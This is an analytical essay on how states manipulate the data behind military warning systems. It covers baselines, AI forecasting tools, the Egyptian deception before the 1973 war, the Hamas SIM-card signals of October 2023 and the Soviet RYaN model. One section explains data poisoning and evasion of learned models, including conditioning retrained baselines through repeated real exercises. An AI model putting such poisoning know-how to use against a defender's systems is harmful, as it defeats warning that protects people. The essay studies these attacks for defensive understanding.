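# How adversaries shape the data that military warning systems learn from

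## How warning systems learn what is normal

Military warning is the branch of intelligence that tries to establish whether another state is preparing to attack. Analysts can rarely observe the decision to attack, so they watch for the preparations it requires, such as moving troops, sending ammunition forward, and stocking blood at hospitals near a border. Observable signs like these, which tend to precede an attack, are called indicators. An analyst, or increasingly a computer model, compares the indicators with the usual level of activity to assess whether the difference is significant.

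The observed state produces most of this evidence and usually knows it is being watched. It can hide its preparations for an attack or fake them. It can also prepare openly and repeatedly without attacking, until the watchers stop reacting. These methods worked on human analysts long before computers. They matter in a new way for models that learn what is normal from past data, because much of that data records the adversary's own conduct.

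### Indicators and baselines

American and British agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948, according to *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), which drew on its author's two decades of practice. The compilers started with logic (no army attacks without supplies or an order), then added what they knew of a particular country's military doctrine and what that country had done in its most recent war or crisis.

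Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* describes the list of 123 warning indicators that the US National Indications Center used during the Cold War. Twenty-eight concerned intercontinental strike forces, 62 general military activity and 33 civilian life. The list included the cancellation of soldiers' leave, the widespread appearance of new codes, the construction of shelters and the sudden recall of Soviet scientists from visits abroad.

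Several entries on that list describe something as unusual or abnormal, such as abnormally large manoeuvres or abnormally high activity in airborne units. These entries are useless without a baseline, the level and pattern of activity that an analyst or a system treats as normal. The same comparison was central to Grabo's method. She thought an attack became more probable the further a build-up departed from normal military behaviour, because states do not ordinarily pay for large concentrations of force they do not intend to use.

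A model calculates the baseline that a human analyst holds partly in memory. A simple model might count the military trains that reach a border region each week, calculate the average and usual spread over some period, and raise an alert when a new week falls far outside that spread. The designer has to choose the period. A fixed baseline comes from one chosen period, so it becomes outdated when an army reorganises or opens a new base. A rolling baseline uses only recent data, perhaps from the last twelve months, and drops old data as new data arrive. Designers use rolling baselines because they adapt to innocent change, but these baselines adapt just as readily to change that an adversary has arranged. How far and how fast an adversary can move a rolling baseline depends on the length of the period and the size of each step.

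Exercises cause the most trouble for any baseline because a large exercise requires the same preparations as an attack. This precursor activity includes moving units, testing communications and stocking fuel. The day before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the US military attaché in Seoul reported considerable movement north of the border. Grabo summarised the report as saying that the units were "possibly" preparing for manoeuvres. In June 1968, two months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Soviet troops entered the country, ostensibly for a Warsaw Pact exercise called Sumava.

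Strategic warning differs from tactical warning, which detects an attack already under way. Satellites and radars that look for missile launches respond to a physical event, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing American systems as semi-automated. Ramsey and Boerner estimated that tactical warning would give US forces a few hours at most. Strategic warning comes earlier and relies on inferring intentions, so it is far more prone to both false alarms (false positives) and missed attacks (false negatives). Each error makes the other more likely. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, notes that the literature treats warning too early as potentially as harmful as warning too late, because officials who have heard several false alarms stop listening.

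### Few attacks to learn from

Warning systems have many ordinary weeks to learn from but few attacks. Grabo thought that no amount of theory could replace watching a country go to war, though she admitted that such cases were rare. The invasion of Czechoslovakia gave American intelligence its most useful evidence since 1945 on how Soviet forces mobilised and moved supplies, and compilers revised their indicator lists accordingly. By then, older cases had become less useful. For example, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 was no longer a reliable guide to how its army would behave, because the army had changed.

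A crisis that ended peacefully was even harder to use, because nobody could be sure which observed moves had been preparations for war. In machine-learning terms, such a case has no reliable label. Grabo also warned that even a major mobilisation might involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and that collectors would see even fewer of them. Any record of past attacks is therefore short and incomplete.

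With so little data, early attempts to put numbers on indicators relied on opinion. Ramsey and Boerner asked five people with experience of warning to score 28 of the 123 indicators against seven possibilities, among them surprise attack, limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Each person made 196 judgements on a scale from −2 (strong evidence against) to +2 (strong evidence for). Some disagreements disappeared once the judges agreed on what the seven possibilities meant, but others remained. The experimenters then averaged the scores for eight indicators and used an IBM 709 computer to see which possibilities could be distinguished using those indicators. Limited war and guerrilla war had nearly the same profile, while the profile for surprise attack was distinct.

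The computer in that experiment only rearranged the views of five experts and learned nothing from past attacks. That is a weak foundation for a forecast, but unlike in later systems, a Soviet exercise could not alter the weights unless the experts decided to.

### What learned systems can do

A learned warning system estimates the chance of an attack from patterns in past data, not only from rules written by experts. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) wrote the fullest public survey of such systems, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. They reviewed three years of literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints.

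The models differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Some give each country a score for political instability, sometimes two years ahead. These scores can be hard to use, since policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, weeks or months ahead. The models closest to military warning predict where something will happen, usually within a week or so. They combine satellite imagery with news and social media, and users apply them to a few places, such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

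Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two apparent successes but give no accuracy figures for either. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a US military tool named Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. A correct prediction means little without a count of false alarms, because a model that forecast an invasion every month would also have forecast the one in February 2022.

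Academic researchers have built early-warning systems too, mostly for civil conflict. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes the usual design, in which separate components cover geography, population, economic conditions and so on. The paper contributes one component, which estimates trends from past conflict events by month and district and extends them forward with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits smooth curves with a margin of uncertainty. Such a component can follow fighting as it spreads, but it has very little data to learn from on a border where nobody has fired a shot for decades.

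Ukrainian forces and NATO have built a model that forecasts Russian drone attacks near the front from past data, weather and battlefield conditions, according to a Ukrainian General Staff statement relayed in InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили ШІ-моделі для атак БпЛА та артилерії* (2026). The developers tested it on real data and prepared it for use in the army's situational-awareness systems. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the forecasts cover drone types, areas and time windows. InternetUA gave no accuracy figure. Even high accuracy would be weak evidence that such a model could forecast surprise invasions, because drones attack along that front constantly and the model has many examples to learn from.

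NATO's Maven Smart System helps headquarters follow a situation and reach decisions faster. It reached full operational capability in August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Its adoption is evidence that commanders now work with AI every day, but not that AI can foresee an attack.

The April 2025 verdict is twenty months old, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so it is not a reliable guide to the present limit. The shortage of examples is harder to fix, because a better model does not add invasions to the historical record. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most collections of conflict data held dozens or hundreds of samples at best, while the people they interviewed wanted tens of thousands of events. Rare events are easier to forecast in weather, because a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that forecasters have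 measured many times. Models trained on little data also tend to fit past conflicts better than new ones, which one interviewee described as fighting the last war.

Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend a family of models that analysts would continuously review, retrain and reweight, with overnight cycles. This makes sense if conditions change without an adversary's influence, but it also shortens the time between an adversary's activity near a border and a change in what the models treat as normal.

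### Three ways to shape the data

An adversary can create gaps in the data through denial, which means keeping an observer from seeing real activity. Units move at night or under cloud, stay off the radio and park under cover. The warning system then has less to react to at the time. If analysts never fill the gaps, the weeks before an attack also go into the training data looking much like any other weeks, and the model learns that the indicators are weaker than they are.

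The adversary can also add false data. Inflatable tanks, radio traffic between units that do not exist and planted news reports create records of events that never happened. These fakes can conceal an attack by pointing to the wrong place, and can cause false alarms that wear out the defender's patience.

The remaining method is to carry out the activity for real and then not attack. Tanks drive to the border and later return to base, and the satellite image of them at the border is authentic, with the correct date and number of tanks. Conditioning means repeating such precursor activity until the observer discounts it, as Egypt did with its exercises near the Suez Canal before October 1973. It is a form of deception because it leads the observer to a false belief that serves the deceiver, even though none of the records are false.

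Which defences can work depends on that difference. A defender can add sensors of another type to make up for missing data, and can check for false data by tracing where a record came from and comparing it with independent sources. Balakrishnan and colleagues call identifying "intentionally hidden, poisoned, or corrupted data" a critical technical challenge, and work on it should help against concealment and fakery. Screening out false records does nothing against conditioning, because the records are all true. Better collection may even strengthen the conditioning, since a system that records every exercise will absorb them into its baseline more thoroughly than one that records half. The defender has to examine how the sequence of true records is changing, for instance with statistical tests for drift, and ask why.

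Conditioning requires large troop movements, which burn fuel, wear out vehicles and take reservists from their jobs, and the defender may respond to each one with an alert of its own. But exercises also train the troops, so the state benefits even if nobody is fooled. This also makes intent hard to prove, because an army that exercises every spring for ordinary reasons shifts its neighbour's baseline just as much as one that does so deliberately.

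### Poisoning and evasion

Computer-security researchers classify attacks on learning systems by when they occur. Data poisoning influences the data used to train or update a model so that it later makes errors that favour the attacker. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model without changing what the model has learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard American taxonomy of these attacks. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists evasion and poisoning separately among the attacks on predictive AI.

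A commander who hides tanks in barns on the eve of an attack is practising evasion. Two years of large exercises can lead a model trained on them to treat columns of tanks as routine, which counts as poisoning if the state intended that effect. Such conditioning needs no access to the defender's computers, unlike the dataset tampering that discussions of poisoning often assume. The defender's own sensors collect the misleading examples, and its own staff correctly label them as weeks without an attack.

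The same act can evade the current model and help poison the next one. Tanks hidden in barns this week go undetected, and they also help poison the next model if the record of a quiet week is used to train it. With overnight retraining, this can happen within hours. A model that never updates can't be poisoned after its release, but the people who read its output can still be affected. It will keep raising alerts at every exercise, and eventually someone may raise the threshold or stop reading.

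### What a build-up is worth

A small calculation shows how true data can mislead. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 1,000, or about one attack every nineteen years. Suppose also that a build-up of forces appears in 95% of the weeks before an attack and in 1% of other weeks. The build-up's likelihood ratio is then 95, meaning it is 95 times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is.

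If the other state starts to exercise so often that a build-up appears in half of all ordinary weeks, the ratio falls to 95 divided by 50, or 1.9. Over 100,000 imaginary weeks, 100 of them before an attack, the counts are as follows.

| | Build-ups rare in ordinary weeks | Build-ups in half of ordinary weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before an attack that have a build-up | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Ordinary weeks that have a build-up | 999 of 99,900 | 49,950 of 99,900 |
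| Likelihood ratio | 95 | 1.9 |
| Chance of attack, given a build-up | 95 of 1,094, or 8.7% | 95 of 50,045, or 0.19% |

In the first case, a build-up raises the chance of attack from 0.1% to 8.7%, which is ample reason to call back soldiers on leave. In the second, it raises the chance to only 0.19%, so a system set to alert at 1% does not alert. Both calculations are correct. Attacks are just as frequent in the second case, and a build-up precedes them just as reliably, but the adversary has made a build-up much weaker evidence that an attack is coming.

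By holding exercises, the adversary has also changed the figure that is easier to influence, which is how often build-ups occur in ordinary weeks. A model can learn this figure from data, but in peacetime the adversary decides what that data will be. Exercises have little effect on the other figure, the 95% of attacks that follow a build-up. Measuring it directly would require around twenty attacks, which would take nearly four centuries at this rate, so a defender has to estimate it from doctrine, other countries' wars or expert judgement.

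The second column rests on the unstated assumption that the chance of an attack stays at 1 in 1,000 while the exercises multiply. If the state is exercising because it has begun to plan a war, the true chance is higher and 0.19% is too low. Analysts cannot detect this from the count of build-ups. The calculation also assumes that a foreign government does not care what the warning system forecasts.

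An indicator that the exercises leave out keeps its value. Suppose a second indicator has the original ratio of 95, and the two are independent given whether an attack is coming. The devalued build-up and this second indicator together then imply about a 15% chance of attack, higher than the build-up alone ever did. How far exercises can weaken a warning system therefore depends a good deal on which preparations an adversary is willing to repeat. Moving tanks to a border and back is routine for an army, but sending fresh blood forward for every exercise is less convenient because red cells keep for only about six weeks.

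## Warnings that had been false before: Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The Egyptian army was six days into an exercise beside the Suez Canal, and it had held a similar one every autumn since 1968. Israeli observers saw most of the preparations for the attack, but military intelligence took them for part of the exercise. In the early hours of 7 October 2023, Israeli officers noticed several signs that Hamas might be about to attack from Gaza. They had seen such signs before and no attack had followed, so they took only small precautions.

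In both cases, a history of harmless activity made a real warning easier to dismiss. It is less clear how much of that activity the attackers staged to deceive, and how much it mattered compared with what Israeli officers already believed.

### Five years of exercises

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the war of June 1967, and the Suez Canal became the front line. To win any of Sinai back, Egyptian troops would have to cross about 200 metres of water, bridge it for their tanks and cut through high sand ramparts on the Israeli side. They needed to practise the crossing but could not do so unseen. Mansour's Egyptian account, *Strategic deception in the October War* (2023), cites regular Israeli reconnaissance flights, American satellites and Israeli watchtowers along the canal.

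Drawing on the memoir of Saad el-Shazly, Egypt's chief of staff in 1973, Edmondson's *Deception Through Perception* (2020) describes a week-long exercise held every autumn from 1968. Each time, the troops rehearsed crossing the canal, establishing a bridgehead and advancing from it. Shazly wrote that the exercises became more elaborate over the years. Five infantry divisions also stayed in defensive positions beside the canal all year, so Israel could not rely on their arrival as a sign of war.

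In 1973 Egypt called up reservists 22 times before the final call-ups of late September. The number of men, the type of unit and the length of service all varied. That variety may have helped Egypt as much as the repetition did. If every call-up had been small, a large one would have stood out, but after call-ups of many sizes, an observer would consider a very wide range normal.

By training in the open, Egypt also showed Israel how it would cross the canal. Avraham Adan, an Israeli general who fought in Sinai in 1973, recalled watching Egyptian troops drop amphibious equipment into the water and practise breaching barriers with water jets. He and his colleagues noticed how much modern equipment the Egyptians had, but concluded that an army willing to train in front of them had "no serious intentions".

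The exercises did not always reassure Israel. It received reports in December 1972, and again in April and May 1973, that Egypt intended to go to war. According to Tovy's *From Maneuvers to War*, the reports described large forces gathering on the west bank of the canal with artillery and bridging equipment. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, which defends the record of Israel's foreign intelligence service, mentions few reports of preparations at the front that spring, so it is uncertain how strong the physical evidence was.

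The Israeli army responded in April with an alert named Blue-White. It formed a new armoured division, moved supply depots closer to the front, revised its plan for fighting on two fronts and called up some reservists at considerable expense. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, insisted throughout that war was very unlikely. No war came, and his standing in the army rose. When he gave the same assurance in the autumn, senior commanders did not question it closely.

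Historians still disagree about what kind of false alarm this was. Tovy thinks it is unclear whether Egypt meant to attack in May. According to ICT's account, Egypt lacked the necessary capabilities until the middle of 1973, which suggests that it had a real war plan but could not yet carry it out. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, was one of the Mossad's senior informants. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, notes the allegation that he was a double agent working for Egypt, in which case Egypt may have planted some of the warnings. Anyone adding the spring of 1973 to a record of past warnings would have to label it a postponed attack, a misunderstanding or a deliberate false alarm, and a model trained on that record would learn something different from each label.

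### Tahrir 41

Egypt began holding autumn exercises because its army needed the training, and its planners later built a deception on that pattern. Mansour dates the first work on the deception plan to May 1971, when Ahmed Ismail became head of the general intelligence service. Anwar Sadat, who had succeeded Nasser as president, discussed an early version with his commanders in July 1972. They started to carry it out that October, when Ismail became minister of war. By then, Egypt had held the exercises for several years.

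In October 1972, Sadat also settled on a more modest war. Egyptian troops would take a strip of land eight to twelve kilometres wide on the east bank of the Suez Canal and hold it under the protection of anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles. Israeli planners had instead prepared for Egypt to try to recover the whole Sinai peninsula.

Egypt scheduled its autumn 1973 exercise, Tahrir ("liberation") 41, for 1 to 7 October. Israel knew the exercise's guidelines and scenario in advance. In the scenario, Egyptian troops would cross the canal, destroy the Israeli forts along it and conquer all of Sinai within seven days. Tovy argues that this objective helped the deception because Egypt was plainly incapable of achieving it. But the early stages of the exercise were close to the real plan.

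Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September, according to Tovy, and more on 30 September. On 4 October, two days before the attack, it released some of them (20,000, according to Edmondson) and announced that the rest would go home when the exercise ended. If both figures are right, at least about 120,000 reservists were still in uniform when the war began. Releasing the others barely weakened Egypt's army, since regular soldiers made up its main fighting force.

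The bridging equipment was harder to explain away, because each convoy needed hundreds of vehicles. Several weeks before the exercise, convoys began making repeated trips to different areas of the canal, hiding part of their load there each time before returning west. An observer who counted the convoys would have seen them come and go, as in any rehearsal, while the equipment accumulated on the west bank. The repeated trips conditioned observers to treat the convoys as routine, and hiding the loads denied them evidence of the buildup.

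Hardly anyone in the Egyptian army knew what the exercise was for. Under the operations order, all units were to return to their peacetime stations afterwards. Division commanders learned the date of the attack on 3 October, and battalion commanders on 5 October. Several ministers, including the foreign minister, were abroad when the war started. This secrecy protected the plan from leaks and made the evidence that Israel could collect more misleading. An Israeli who intercepted a call between two Egyptian officers would usually have heard men who believed they were on an exercise.

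Other measures were more theatrical. Units listed soldiers who wished to make the pilgrimage to Mecca and sent the lists on open channels for Israel to intercept. Soldiers swam and fished in the canal until the morning of the attack. Egyptian officials encouraged press reports that the army maintained its equipment badly and that Egypt and Syria had quarrelled. Unlike the exercises, some of these stories were false or exaggerated, so a careful reader could have detected the deception.

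### What Israeli intelligence saw

On 30 September the Israeli general staff heard that the Syrian army was in position for war and that Egypt would begin a major exercise the next day. Israeli fighters had shot down twelve Syrian aircraft on 13 September, and the staff thought Syria might retaliate with a raid or a day of fighting, but did not expect all-out war. Military intelligence described the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise.

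Not everyone agreed. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, on 1 October and again on 3 October a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his superior documents pointing to Egyptian war preparations. Late on 4 October, Israel learned that Soviet aircraft were on their way to evacuate the families of Soviet officials from Egypt and Syria. According to declassified CIA files cited in *The Yom Kippur War*, by Segal, Ahn and Jalota, American intelligence confirmed on 5 October that the activity in Egypt was on a much larger scale than any previous exercise.

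That same day, Israeli military intelligence distributed a review of the Egyptian and Syrian armies. It listed many warning indicators and acknowledged that Egypt's emergency deployment along the canal might seem to suggest an attack. But it concluded that war was unlikely, on the grounds that Egypt had not changed its assessment of the balance of forces. By this time, five of the research department's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who received the review did not know this.

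The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that the deployment was "without precedent" in its size and orientation towards the fronts. Military intelligence had nonetheless explained it as an exercise like those of previous years. The commission added that this explanation had made Zeira too cautious about using additional means of collecting intelligence, which might have revealed more. At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira finally warned that war would begin at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m. Israeli plans had assumed at least 24 hours' notice to mobilise the reserves, who made up most of the army.

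A simple statistical alarm might have done better than the officers here. A model that had learned the usual size of an Egyptian exercise and flagged much larger ones would probably have raised an alert in the first week of October. The officers saw the same increase but classified the event by its type, and exercises were familiar. However, the exercises had been growing for years, so a model that projected this growth forward would have expected a bigger one in 1973 and might not have raised an alert.

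The Soviet evacuation differed from the other signs because no exercise required it. According to the Agranat Commission, military intelligence began to lose confidence in its estimate on the morning of 5 October, a few hours after news of the evacuation arrived. The timing suggests that an indicator from outside the exercise could still serve as a warning, although other reports were arriving at the same time.

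### Deception or self-deception

Egyptian writers tend to credit the plan. Mansour calls it a work of genius that was pivotal to the war's outcome. Edmondson, an American army officer, similarly argues, in more measured language, that the exercises and Sadat's statements conditioned the Israelis and so delayed their decisions. The Agranat Commission also accepted that the enemy had misled the army "under the guise of an exercise".

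The commission put most of the blame on what Israelis called the conception. This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to acquire the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976. In April 1973, the month of the Blue-White alert, the chief of staff and his deputy said they did not expect war before the middle of 1977. The belief had been a reasonable inference while Egypt wanted all of Sinai back, but it no longer applied once Sadat had settled for a narrow strip within range of his own missiles.

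Several facts favour the commission's view. The five analysts who expected war had seen the same exercises as everyone else. In the spring, Zeira justified dismissing the danger by citing Egypt's inability to strike targets inside Israel, and the review of 5 October relied on a similar argument. According to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, told the commission that the available material should have led people to expect war unless Israel's policy changed greatly. Rezk notes that even Egyptian accounts that praise the plan express surprise that Israel missed the meaning of the final preparations.

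Some critics question whether the conception explains the failure. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that documents from the period do not show intelligence officers clinging to a dogma. A companion article, *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, questions the commission's motives. One member, Yigael Yadin, had recommended in 1963 that the prime minister hear from several intelligence chiefs, with an adviser to sort out their views. A finding that military intelligence had too much influence suited his proposal. This is a reason to read the commission's conclusions with some care, but it does not change the content of the 5 October review.

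Rezk makes a different correction, based on British and American records. Although Egypt was hiding its intention to attack, analysts in both countries largely understood that Sadat might fight a limited war for political ends. But they doubted that his army was capable of it, partly because Israel doubted it too. If this is right, the decisive error outside Israel was to underestimate Egypt's ability, which Egypt had done much to improve and had displayed in exercises every year.

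The two explanations are also hard to separate because Egypt knew about the conception and encouraged it. According to Tovy, Sadat ordered a study of Israeli thinking on security, based largely on Israeli leaders' press interviews. Egyptian officials then fed the press stories of military weakness that matched what those leaders already believed. In terms of the likelihood-ratio example, the exercises made a build-up weaker evidence of attack and the conception lowered the Israelis' initial estimate of the chance of war, either of which would have made the warning less persuasive.

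Israeli estimates written before each exercise from 1968 onwards would help settle the matter. If repetition made the analysts less attentive, the early estimates should show more concern about similar activity than the later ones. If the conception was responsible, concern should have risen and fallen with estimates of Egyptian air power, however many exercises had taken place. It would also help to know when each of the five analysts came to expect war. If they did so by 1 October, the exercise had not deceived the people who knew the evidence best, and the error came from how military intelligence turned their views into an estimate. If it took the news of 4 and 5 October to persuade them, the exercise had gained Egypt several days.

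Military intelligence did not think that the Syrian army was on an exercise, yet it still considered an all-out Syrian attack unlikely. This suggests that the mistake did not require an exercise, but the evidence is limited because the estimate about Syria depended on the estimate about Egypt, which the Egyptian exercise had influenced.

On this evidence, the conception explains the final estimate better than the exercises do. The review of 5 October presented the warning signs but set them aside because of a belief about Egypt's calculations. The exercises probably mattered more in the preceding week, when they offered an ordinary explanation for each new movement and discouraged Zeira from looking harder. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* likewise names both Arab deception and the Israeli preconception. The expensive alert in the spring reinforced both by making another mobilisation harder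 to justify and Zeira harder to contradict.

An earlier warning might not have saved Israel from its first defeats. In the BESA Center's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), Gershon Hacohen, a retired Israeli general, argues that two or three more days of warning could have helped against Syria but not against Egypt. Israeli tanks and aircraft were using methods that did not work against the missiles Egypt had brought to the canal. The success of the crossing is therefore a poor measure of how well the deception worked.

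### The night of 6 October 2023

Hamas is hard to compare with Egypt because it was not a state, although it had governed the Gaza Strip since 2007 and commanded organised brigades there. It had no national reserve to call up and no bridging convoys to move, and its fighters lived a short distance from the border. An attack therefore required far fewer visible preparations than Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal, so Israeli intelligence had to watch for smaller signs.

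One of these signs was the activation of Israeli SIM cards, which would let fighters use their phones on Israeli networks after crossing the border. Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, published a summary of its inquiry in March 2025. According to Michigan Public (2025), the inquiry found that Hamas had gradually activated 45 cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Agents had dismissed the activations because a similar number of cards had become active during the same period a year earlier.

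According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, an Israeli military inquiry, also published in 2025, counted at least five warning signs that night. They included the SIM cards, suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment and some less clear indicators. Intelligence officials found an explanation for each, mainly arguing that similar incidents had occurred in the preceding weeks, months and years.

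Israeli security forces responded to some of the signs. At 2.45 a.m. they received a report about dozens of SIM cards, according to JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7*. At 3.03 a.m. the Shin Bet told other security agencies that several Hamas brigades were activating their phone networks and that this, together with other signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity". At 4.30 a.m. the head of the agency briefed his deputies, and the agency sent a team south in case of an infiltration. Hamas attacked two hours later, on a much larger scale than Israeli officers had prepared for.

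JNS's *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm* describes an initial assumption that Hamas was holding a drill, as it had before. Israeli intelligence had little other evidence to challenge that assumption. Lookouts on the border saw nothing suspicious. The only drone routinely flying over Gaza did not turn on its camera until 4 a.m., and the military's listening unit had stopped monitoring Hamas field operatives well before the war, according to Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*. Israeli intelligence explained away a great deal of evidence in 1973, but in 2023 it had much less evidence, partly because of its own decisions about what to collect.

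### How much the history was worth

The published accounts differ over how unusual the SIM cards were. The Shin Bet's inquiry put the number at 45, close to the previous year's. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) had earlier reported that Hamas activated far more cards than before and over a wider area. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military and the Shin Bet had already denied a report of 1,000 simultaneous activations and put the number in the dozens. The inquiry's figure is later and more precise, so it deserves more weight on the number of cards, but it does not settle whether they were activated over a wider area.

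The Shin Bet compared the activity with the previous October, much as an automatic alarm with a seasonal baseline compares activity with the same time in an earlier year. A model that only counted SIM cards would have shown nothing unusual. If Israel Hayom is right about the wider area, a model that also recorded where the cards came on might have raised an alert. Adversaries rarely repeat an activity exactly, but a defender can detect the difference only by measuring the feature that changes.

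A short calculation shows how little a few harmless activations can establish. Suppose that each activation has the same unknown chance, *p*, of coming before an attack, and that the activations are independent. The probability that *n* activations all pass without an attack is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out values of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely, which leaves the following upper limits on *p*.

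| Harmless episodes so far | Highest chance of attack not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 22 | about 13% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

One harmless activation in October 2022 was therefore consistent with almost any chance that the next would precede an attack. Even 22 harmless episodes, the number of Egyptian call-ups in 1973 before the final ones, would be consistent with a chance of about one in eight. The military inquiry referred to many other incidents, which would strengthen the record if they were comparable. But they were a mixture of rocket movements, drills and phone activations over several years, rather than many repeats of the same event.

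Israeli officers had reasons besides the SIM cards to think an attack unlikely, and it would have been unreasonable to start from no opinion. According to DW, the military inquiry identified the belief that Hamas did not want war as a key misconception, one that kept decision-makers from taking steps that might have stopped the attack. Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, had begun planning it as early as 2017. The belief played much the same part as the conception had in 1973. Officials could point to earlier SIM card activations that had proved harmless, but such a short record would hardly have reassured someone who thought Hamas was looking for an opportunity.

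The calculation also assumes, to the attacker's advantage, that activations are independent events with a fixed risk of attack. But Hamas decided which activation would accompany an attack, so it could run any number of drills and then use the same procedure for the real operation. The earlier drills would contain no information about when that would happen.

Israel had already tried using a second agency to avoid relying too much on a single judgement. The Agranat Commission criticised the government's dependence on military intelligence as its only source of assessments before the 1973 war. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) explains that by 2023 military intelligence and the Shin Bet shared the analysis of Gaza. Yet both cited earlier incidents to discount the signs they saw on the night before the 7 October attack. A second agency is less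 useful as a check when it has learned from the same history as the first, just as a second model is when it has been trained on the same data.

### Which false alarms were deliberate

The evidence that Egypt intended to mislead Israel is strong for some actions and weak for others. Egypt released reservists, broadcast the pilgrimage lists and moved the bridging equipment back and forth to mislead, and Egyptian officers later described much of this in their memoirs. The exercises of 1968 to 1970 came before any deception plan that Mansour describes, but they still conditioned Israeli observers. The 22 call-ups of 1973 fall somewhere in between, because they tested the mobilisation system and also made the final call-up look normal. Edmondson treats the exercises and mobilisation procedures as a foundation for the later deception, which is consistent with both purposes.

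The evidence that Hamas deliberately conditioned Israel is much weaker. Israel Hayom describes the earlier activations as training exercises, and JNS's report on the SIM cards calls them tests. The Jewish Chronicle's *Just before October 7, thousands of Israeli sim cards activated in Gaza* (2024) adds that Hamas held large exercises in the months before the attack. A force planning a complicated raid has to test its phones and rehearse its routes anyway, so the drills alone do not prove that Hamas meant to make Israel less attentive.

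Good evidence that Hamas deliberately conditioned Israel would include an internal order to activate the phones so that Israel would notice, activations that served no training purpose, or records showing that Hamas studied Israel's response and adjusted the next drill. Without such evidence, it is safer to conclude that Hamas trained for an attack and benefited as Israel grew used to the training.

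## The Soviet computer model for predicting a nuclear attack

In 1973 and 2023, Israeli officers saw preparations for an attack and thought they were exercises. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence feared the opposite, that a NATO exercise might be the start of a nuclear attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, ran an early-warning programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

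RYaN had two parts: a computer model that calculated how strong the Soviet Union was compared with the United States, and KGB officers abroad who looked for signs that NATO was preparing to strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest public account of the model. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The National Security Archive (2015), an American research organisation, fought for 12 years to get the secret report released, and succeeded in October 2015. Censors removed the sources for many of the report's claims about the model, so outsiders cannot check those claims.

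### A score out of 100

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without a computer model.

Military and economic specialists built the model from 40,000 weighted elements. The board did not have the list, but the elements reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

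The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior to the United States |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. But the board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans, or that the Politburo had prepared any plans based on its scores. The board also could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo.

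Specialists chose RYaN's factors and their weights, much as five experts had done in Ramsey and Boerner's far smaller experiment. A model could not have learned the weights from past cases because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack.

The model's score measured only the relative strength of the United States and the Soviet Union, not the chance of an attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. If that assumption was wrong, better data would not have improved the warning.

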